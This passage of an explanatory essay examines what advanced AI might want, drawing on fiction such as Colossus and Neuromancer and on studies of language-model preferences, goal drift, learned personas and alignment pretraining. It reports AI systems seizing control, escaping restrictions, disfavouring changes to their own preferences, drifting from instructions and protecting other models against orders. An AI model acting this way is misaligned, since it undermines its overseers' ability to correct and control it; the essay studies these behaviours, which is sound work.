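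The Minds in *Excession* (1996) have several kinds of social goals. One ship has spent decades looking after a solitary pregnant woman, and it goes to great trouble to bring her former lover to see her because it feels partly responsible for what went wrong between them. Another ship is as powerful as ever but has lost the respect of other Minds, who shun it because it reads people's thoughts without permission.

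Like Banks, Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't expect a machine to care about people unless something in its making leads it to. The other half of Banks's premise, that a mind with no bias at all always leaves the material universe, is odd, because such a mind would have no reason either to leave or to stay. The prediction holds only if all such minds prefer what is on the other side. In Häggström's terms, where goals drift until they settle, every unattached mind would settle on Subliming, and Banks gives little idea of why.

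Departures like these would also mislead the people left behind. If builders made a thousand minds and the 990 with no attachment to the material world left immediately, the remaining ten would all be attached to something in it. A citizen who met only those ten might conclude that great intelligence makes a mind fond of people.

### Rule as a means to peace

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States of North America gives a computer permanent control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a direct link to it. The two begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging theories that no human can follow. When the alarmed leaders cut the link, each machine launches a missile at the other's country, and the leaders give in. Colossus then announces that it controls the world.

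Colossus is a defence computer, so it has an ordinary reason to insist on a link with Guardian, which controls the missiles that Colossus exists to guard against. Its insistence also looks like loneliness. We could separate the two motives by telling Colossus about a third computer, equally clever, that only ran a railway. If Colossus wanted company, it would ask for a link to that computer too.

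In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the two machines fuse into one. This is a further clue that they weren't seeking companionship, since merging would leave each without a friend. A machine that wanted to prevent war would lose nothing by merging and would no longer have a rival.

Colossus is the clearest example in these stories of an agent seeking power as a means to an end. In the film, it proclaims that it has prevented war, which is the goal its designers gave it. Only its methods have expanded. It takes control of the weapons because people who have them may use them. After the two governments secretly try to disarm its missiles, it watches everyone and detonates two of the missiles to punish the sabotage. Like Russell's coffee robot, it needs no hatred or pride to do this.

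LeCun thought that nobody clever enough to build such a robot would leave out the safeguards. The plot of *Colossus* suggests one reason they might. The government makes the foolish but reasoned decision to build an impregnable computer, because an enemy could also use any off switch that the government could reach.

The final conversation fits this reading less well. Colossus tells its designer, Charles Forbin, that people will come to love it. If they did, it would presumably need fewer missiles to control them, so their love might be another means to peace. But resignation would work nearly as well, and the remark is more useful to the author than to Colossus, because it gives Forbin something terrible to reply to. He answers "Never!", and the novel ends with "Never?"

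### Wants that change as the mind grows

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the American military builds a computer, Golem, to help fight wars. Once Golem has become far more intelligent than its builders, it loses interest and gives up its military purpose, because it finds that their requirements are not logically consistent. Piekutowski's *To Hear the Other* describes the book as transcripts of the machine's lectures, with a foreword and an afterword by fictional human scientists. Golem pauses its own development for a while so that it can still talk to people. Then it stops communicating, and the scientists don't know why.

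A general who wants each of two armies to be stronger than the other has an inconsistent goal, and a clever enough adviser would notice that it can't be achieved. The adviser might then help him find the nearest goal that made sense, as de Blanc's agent does when its old picture of the world turns out to be wrong. Golem instead drops strategy and turns to questions about evolution and the mind. Lem said that curiosity was the one trait Golem shared with people. Häggström could therefore say, without contradicting the plot, that Golem's final goal was always to find things out and that strategy was only the first topic it was given.

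If Golem is only curious, it may have fallen silent because it had learned what it could from the conversation, not out of contempt. Talking may also be a burden. Lem writes that he came to think a brain could be separated from a personality, which is why Golem says that simulating a particular character would constrain its mind.

Samantha, in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), is an operating system with a woman's voice and plenty of personality, which she traces to the characters of the many programmers who wrote her. She and her owner, a lonely man called Theodore, fall in love. She learns very fast and begins to spend time with other operating systems. Eventually she admits that she is talking to 8,316 others while she talks to him, and is in love with 641 of them. In the end all the operating systems leave together for somewhere she can't describe to him. Their choice of company fits Aristotle's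 view that only equals can really be friends.

Samantha insists that she doesn't love Theodore any less for loving the others. He has lost his place as the only one she loves, a positional good that she can't give to both him and 641 other people. So the film shows two quite different changes: Samantha comes to love others as well, and then she leaves.

Samantha's departure is harder to explain. She compares being with Theodore to reading a book she loves, but so slowly that the words have drifted almost infinitely far apart. If she divided her attention equally among 8,317 conversations, his would take up about 0.012 per cent of it. She could leave a slower version of herself with him and hardly notice the effort. Either she no longer wants his company, despite what she tells him, or she is going somewhere she can't contact him from. Outgrowing human company doesn't by itself explain why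 she leaves, because the more she grows, the smaller the share of her attention she needs to keep that company.

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) begins with Wintermute, an artificial intelligence that wants to be free. A rich family owns it, and a police force exists to stop machines like it from becoming too intelligent. Wintermute recruits a hacker called Case and several others to break the locks that limit it, so that it can merge with the family's other AI, Neuromancer.

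Breaking the locks would make sense for almost any agent whose goal would be easier to achieve with more intelligence. Merging is riskier because the combined mind might not want what Wintermute wanted, so goal-content integrity would normally give Wintermute a reason to hold back. But in Gibson's novel, Case concludes that one of the family, now dead, must have built in a compulsion to get free and unite with Neuromancer. If the merger itself is Wintermute's final goal, it has no reason to care what the merged mind wants afterwards. Neuromancer has no such compulsion and tries to prevent the merger.

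Once the two have merged, that goal is satisfied. Case asks the new mind what it does now, and it says that it talks to its own kind. It has found another in the Centauri system, through radio transmissions that humans recorded in the 1970s but could not identify. Gibson doesn't explain where the new want came from. It may belong to Neuromancer, the half with a personality. Or the premise may be that any mind with nothing left to achieve will look for an equal. That would need an argument, because a merged mind with no social goal could just as well have gone quiet.

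The table sorts the six by where the want came from, and for each one gives a plot change that would probably have led to a different ending.

| Work | What the mind comes to want | Where the want comes from | What might have prevented the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | A companion, then revenge | Inherited from the people and books it learned from | A family that let him stay |
| The Culture novels | To look after people and keep other Minds' respect | Inherited from its makers' civilisation | Makers who left their outlook out |
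| *Colossus* | Contact with Guardian, then control of everyone | Derived as a means to preventing war | An off switch that worked |
| *Golem XIV* | Knowledge, then silence | Changed by growth | Strategic aims that made sense |
| *Her* | Theodore's love, then the company of other systems | Inherited, then changed by growth | A slower copy that stayed |
| *Neuromancer* | Freedom and merger, then its own kind | Built in by its maker, then changed by growth | A maker who left the compulsion out |

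Only one of the six minds comes to its main want by working out that it would help achieve another goal, although Bostrom and Omohundro expect this route to apply most widely. We can't judge how common each route is in fiction from six works chosen for their differences. But we might expect writers to neglect reasoning of this kind, because a story about a machine that takes over the world as a step towards something else is hard to end, and even Colossus ends up talking about love.

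### What a story is evidence of

Yudkowsky complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a story.

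Yudkowsky thinks that people treat a film's plot as something that happened once, on a planet much like ours, and then ask whether it will happen again. He doesn't think that they believe the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. He caught himself treating fiction this way when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting a brain to a computer wouldn't make a person much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional man.

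Stories are unreliable evidence partly because writers choose plots that will interest an audience. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's question about when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more likely than a war that human heroes win, but it would be dull to watch. Writers also need motives that readers can follow, such as those of a jilted creature, so a machine that wants to arrange molecules in a pattern no human finds interesting probably couldn't be the main character of a novel.

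Imagine that only two in every hundred possible superintelligent machines would want love, revenge or freedom in a way that people recognise. Imagine also that a writer is a hundred times as likely to pick either of those two as any one of the other 98. The share of stories about recognisable machines would then be

(2 × 100)/(2 × 100 + 98) = 200/298

or about 67 per cent, while the true share was 2 per cent. These figures are made up, but the point doesn't depend on them. If writers would choose lonely machines whatever real machines were going to be like, the number of lonely machines in fiction tells us nothing about how many there will be.

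Detail is a separate problem, because each added event makes a story more vivid but less probable. Yudkowsky points out that an author can't write "I don't know" in place of what happens next, even if a character doesn't know, so the author has to keep choosing events. A plot with ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true in full.

He also measures the problem in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. In his example, the future shown in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, is a 100-bit proposition, or one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these down to four, and only then would it make sense to ask about this particular future. Someone who starts by asking whether it will happen has skipped nearly all of this narrowing, and so has someone who starts by asking whether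 a superintelligent agent will be more like Colossus or more like Samantha.

Superintelligent characters raise a further difficulty, because no author is superintelligent. Lem could say that Golem had surpassed humanity, but he still had to write its lectures himself. He calls the book a magnifying projector whose images, at a smaller scale, would turn out to be his own views. But he didn't share Golem's view that human emotions are redundant, and he wanted readers to take its parting from humanity with tongue in cheek. The book is good evidence of what Lem thought about intellect and personality in the 1970s, but it is only as good as Lem's reasons as evidence about what a machine like Golem would want.

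A broad survey shows what people look for in such stories, although it doesn't remove these problems. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sort their findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear, and connect the hopes to the fears through the idea of control.

| Hope | Matching fear |
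|---|---|
| A much longer life | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People becoming redundant to one another |
| Power over others | Machines turning against us |

These are all things that humans want or dread, and most of them need no particular motive in the machine. A man could lose his job to a program that wanted nothing, or stop seeing his friends because he preferred an obedient companion. Only the last fear clearly requires machines to act against people, and *Colossus* shows that they could do so without ill will. So if the survey represents AI stories fairly, they are mainly about humans, as one would expect of stories written by and for people. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then turned the eight categories into claims about AI and asked members of the public to evaluate them. That method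 can measure how people feel about the hopes and fears, but not how realistic they are.

Invented cases are still useful against claims that something is impossible, because one coherent example is enough to refute such a claim. Philosophers use cases such as Gandhi being offered a murder pill, or Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays, in this way. Golem is a fair counterexample to the claim that every intelligent being must want company, unless someone finds a contradiction in the description of it. Colossus also fairly challenges the claim that a machine could rule the world only out of a love of power.

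A good plot shows that we can conceive of a motive, but not that anyone could build a machine with that motive or is likely to. Even conceiving of it proves little, because readers can follow a story about something impossible without noticing. Many people enjoy novels in which a traveller changes his own past, for example.

Fiction is perhaps most useful for finding premises that nobody had thought to question. *Her* distinguishes losing interest in someone from loving too many others at once, a difference that is easy to miss when discussing whether a superintelligent agent would still want companionship. *Frankenstein* raises the problem of promises made on behalf of someone who doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky would probably object that borrowed stories also stop people from thinking up their own possibilities, which he considers the most damaging thing about them. The risk seems smaller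 when a reader takes a single premise from the story and argues about that.

Stories can also affect the machines that people build. Dihal, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls Asimov's laws of robotics a storytelling device, and finds it slightly terrifying that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them. Asimov needed laws that could go wrong, because robots that obeyed them without difficulty would have given him little material for stories. Cave and Dihal argue more generally that ideas about AI can influence how people develop and regulate it, even when those ideas have little to do with the technology. Stories can now also affect AI more directly, because developers train language models on writing that includes stories about machines that want to be free.

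## What trained AI systems show so far

A language model learns from such stories by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions as a helpful assistant. No one writes down a utility function for it at either stage, but it might still come to prefer some things to others. Researchers can look for such preferences by offering it choices.

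### Whether preferences become more coherent

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

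They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. A model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the parrot has a mean of 1, another outcome has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of utilities came close to predicting a model's answers, its preferences would not be coherent.

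The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles of preference, like the one that kept Omohundro's driver going in circles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent.

Larger models also seemed to value some things as means to an end. In one kind of test, one situation had a 70 per cent chance of leading to a good ending and another had a 20 per cent chance. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the situations should be worth 7 and 2. The larger the model, the closer its preferences came to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the probabilities unrealistic.

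Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, then compared the scores with the models' utilities. Models of every size moderately favoured power that didn't involve coercion. Most of the larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power, though a few capable ones did not. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, but the researchers say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

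The preferences of different models grew more alike as the models grew more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. Models that got better at learning the same text would agree more closely, so the pattern could appear even if intelligence itself doesn't lead to particular goals. Armstrong thought it very unlikely that intelligence does.

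Critics objected that the results depend heavily on wording. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. One critic reran part of the study and found that GPT-4o's preferences among nations and religions became much weaker when the question spelled out what would be lost under each choice. A member of the research team replied that the new wording described a different situation, but agreed that the models had no single utility function. The exchange rates also moved much closer to one for one when the models could reason before answering.

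The basic finding has held up better than the exchange rates. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reproduces it with new sets of questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to the choices of seven recent models on four topics, then uses them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions averaged 94 per cent accuracy, with a low of 89 per cent.

Models are less consistent when they give numbers than when they rank options. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various things. If the person would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a kettle, they should pay £10 to swap the kettle for the lamp. The models' answers departed so far from this rule that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. Because the models were judging someone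 else's preferences, this is only indirect evidence about their own.

A system can rank outcomes coherently without wanting any of them. Someone who had read all of another person's letters could answer 500 questions as that person would, with almost no contradictions, and not care about any of the outcomes. A better reader would answer more consistently. Larger models' rankings could be more coherent at least partly because those models are better at this kind of imitation.

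### Whether mistakes point towards a goal

A system with a settled goal of its own should go wrong in the same direction each time. We can picture this with three thermostats, all set to 20 degrees, and four temperature readings from each room.

| Readings | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 24, 24, 24 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 16, 24, 16, 24 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
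| 19, 21, 19, 21 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bias is the distance between the average reading and the target, and variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their average. A visitor would think the thermostat in the first room wanted 24 degrees, but wouldn't think the second wanted any particular temperature. The third is far more accurate than either, but all of its error comes from variance.

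Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what they call error-incoherence, the share of a language model's error that comes from variance. They tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

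Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared each model's answers to the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others but considerably less coherent.

The effect of model size varied. In one family of models, the larger ones made errors that were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

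This is compatible with what Mazeika and colleagues found, because choosing between A and B takes one step, while a programming task may take hundreds. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still be poor at bringing about the outcome it ranks highest. The arguments for instrumental convergence assume an agent that can do both.

Inconsistent errors are also easier to remove than consistent ones. Suppose a model's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 9, so variance makes up 90 per cent of the error. Averaging nine independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and its share of the error to 50 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging reduces variance in this way, but they point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average its actions, such as sending an email. A superintelligent agent could still compare several plans before acting on one.

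The study provides little evidence about unwanted goals. Researchers can measure bias only against a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they believed training had aimed at the right thing. A physics test, for example, would give a model that secretly wanted power no reason to reveal it. The researchers expect consistent error to become dominant as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

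### Whether agents stick to their instructions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each one either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The models then received news articles and emails that favoured the other aim, but never an order to change. The researchers scored goal drift by comparing each model's behaviour under this pressure with its behaviour without it. A model that normally put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares, but only 60 per cent under pressure, would score 0.2.

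When models were simply told to maximise profits, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With emissions as the goal, the scores were only 0.25 to 0.37. Telling a model that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift, especially in the two more capable models.

Messages worked best when they appealed to the helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty that developers train into models. When a model drifts from pursuing profits towards lowering emissions, the cause may therefore be more a conflict between an instruction and a preference it already had than a loss of purpose.

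Another of their experiments is relevant to how means become ends. The agent first had to make money, because a richer fund could do more about emissions, and then go back to cutting emissions. After a long period of making money, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially from the goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini did so after only 16 rounds of trading. The models more often kept old shares they should have sold than bought new ones of the wrong kind, much as the retired nurse kept getting up at three.

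To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making period with one very long, meaningless message. The models mostly drifted much less, so the length of the record wasn't the main cause. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, the models drifted more as the number of these replies grew. This suggests that the models were continuing a pattern, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

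Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models or model versions newer than GPT-4o mini in the same simulation, and under pressure alone they hardly drifted in 30 rounds. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted and passed its record to a newer model. Several of the newer models continued in the wrong direction, and others could state the goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading experiments.

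The researchers also changed the instruction itself after 15 rounds, from profits to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. A version of the same Claude model that reasons before answering was good at switching.

A habit of continuing the record explains the result as well as the idea that the first two were guarding their final goals. A model with this habit would keep an old goal if its own trades had served that goal, and would abandon its current goal if an earlier agent's trades had not served it. Goal-content integrity is different because it applies to an agent that foresees what it would do with another goal and objects.

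These experiments suggest that newer models follow their instructions more consistently under direct pressure, but that this depends on what else is in their context. Most of the trading tests used 10 simulated runs, and a trial in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of another agent's record varies with the setting. The experiments also tested goals given in a prompt. Goals from training might last much longer, or training might not instill them at all.

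### Characters learned from human writing

If models have preferences, those preferences sometimes look surprisingly human. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain this in *The Persona Selection Model* by comparing a language model to an author. Predicting the next line of a novel or an online argument requires inferring what the people in it want, so the model learns to simulate a huge number of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and chatbot users are mostly talking to that character.

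Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe some odd examples of the model's behavior. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". While running a vending business, it told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The researchers also started a reply for Claude with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded an interest in paperclips, but the training data included plenty of text in which dangerous AIs want to make them.

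The account also explains why models began to express wishes to harm people or rule the world after researchers trained them to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for. A person who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. When users in the training examples explicitly asked for flawed code, the models didn't begin to express such wishes, because a helpful character would also have complied.

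Training on human text poses a problem for Pinker, Zador and LeCun's argument. AI systems never went through natural selection, but the people who wrote their training text are products of it, and they wrote a great deal about ambition, jealousy and loneliness. A model can learn to continue such writing without having had ancestors who competed for rank. This is a plausible source of the Bing chatbot's declarations.

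Nobody knows whether anything in a trained model has goals besides the Assistant character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views. On the first, the model is a neutral machine for running simulations, and only the characters in it want things. On the second, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves them. They favour neither extreme, but they report one experiment that is hard to explain on a simple version of the first view.

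In one experiment, a person offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a problem about dice, which Claude likes, and tails means a seriously harmful request, which it dislikes. The text stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Although the model was writing the person's words, it favoured the result the Assistant prefers. Before its assistant training, the same model usually gave the two results about equal chances. The model itself may want something, or it may have become like an author who gives the hero good luck.

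### Training on good and bad examples

The persona account predicts that stories about AI affect how an AI behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and a second from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents in which AIs faced a temptation. The AIs gave in to it in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. The invented documents included science fiction, film plots, news articles, lectures and research papers.

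They then described thousands of situations to each model and offered it two actions. The bad action usually had some practical appeal, such as gaining resources. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any assistant training.

| Training text | Situations that the added documents covered | Situations that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
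| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to situations that the documents hadn't covered. One reason may be that ordinary text already describes many hostile machines, so a few more make little difference. Tice and colleagues found that good examples also worked when added only in the last 1 per cent of this training.

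Assistant training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. After assistant training, the model given extra examples of bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one, contrary to what a simple theory of imitation predicts. Perhaps it had learned to recognise bad behaviour well enough for the later training to discourage it.

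All four models were small, and training several copies of each to measure the effect of chance was too expensive. Each question offered only two written options. Tice and colleagues describe their scores as measures of propensity, not capability. The experiment is good evidence that a model's representation of how an AI behaves comes partly from its training text. It doesn't show whether a model that picks the good option would still pick it if the bad one brought a reward.

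### How models treat other models

An AI that cared about other AIs would have something like a social goal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it evaluated, from several companies, sometimes acted to protect another model, even though nobody had given them that goal and it conflicted with their instructions. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggest that the models might be repeating a human pattern of protecting others, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might feel "something resembling AI solidarity".

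AI agents also show milder forms of favouritism. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), agents divided rewards between their own group and another, and gave more to their own even though little distinguished the groups. The bias vanished when they learned that the other group was human, but it could return when they weren't sure of this.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) examines which groups' majority opinions models go along with. The models didn't discount a human consensus, but they favoured a consensus of AIs more strongly than that of any other group they belonged to. The paper calls this a bias without a motive, because the usual explanation for such bias in humans, the conditions in which our species evolved, doesn't apply to models. The paper doesn't establish whether training caused the favouritism, because developers publish little about how they teach models to treat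 other AIs.

Attachment, role-play and usefulness could each produce behaviour like this, and they predict different things. Suppose a model protects another program called Beta.

| Change to the situation | If it is attached to Beta | If it is playing a loyal colleague | If Beta is useful to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally able stranger replaces Beta | It protects the stranger less | It depends on how the text presents the stranger | It protects the stranger as much |
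| Beta can no longer help with anything | It still protects Beta | It probably still protects Beta | It stops |
| The text mentions Beta only as a numbered process | It still protects Beta, if it recognises it | It probably stops | It still protects Beta |

Role-play seems to explain the published results best. Agents favour a group they have only just joined, before they have had time to become attached to anyone in it. A bias that depends on whether the agent believes a label also looks like learned behaviour, combined with a learned rule about humans. It is hard to rule out that agents act this way because it is useful, but protecting another model at the expense of the assigned task doesn't help with that task.

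A system that is only role-playing loyalty can still do harm if its actions have real effects. But whether the loyalty is role-play affects what we should expect from a more capable system. Giving the system a different role could remove role-played loyalty, whereas an agent that was actually attached would have a reason to protect its attachment.

### What models say and what they choose

If a chatbot is asked whether it is lonely, its answer may not match the choices it makes. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, although its choices imply that it does. "AI Revealed Preferences" cites research in which different models professed nearly identical values but often behaved in ways that didn't match them.

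Models' stated goals can also match their behaviour. At the end of the trading simulation, Arike and colleagues asked each model what its goal was, and the models that had drifted further from their assigned goal more often named a different one. Each model could have inferred its answer from the long record of its trades, as an outside reader could, so the result doesn't show that the models could inspect their own motives.

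A model's choices are better evidence of its preferences than its statements only if the choices have consequences. "AI Revealed Preferences" criticizes some earlier tests for using imaginary cases, where the choice had no consequences for the model and the model had no reason to think it did. "When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives" took outcomes that each model had ranked consistently, used them in behavioural experiments, and found a gap between the rankings and what the models did.

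Even if a model consistently gave something up to gain power, freedom or companionship, we still wouldn't know whether a superintelligent agent would want them. The studies of scale compare different models, each with its own training. None of them follows a single agent as its intelligence grows, so we can't be sure how any one agent's goals would change. Developers may also build superintelligent systems with far more trial-and-error training and far less imitation of human text. Marks and colleagues think this could produce goals that don't belong to any character the model plays.

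The models in these studies have also never had an opportunity to seize power, so a model's preference for a paragraph about modest influence over one about conquest may not show what it would do if it had one.
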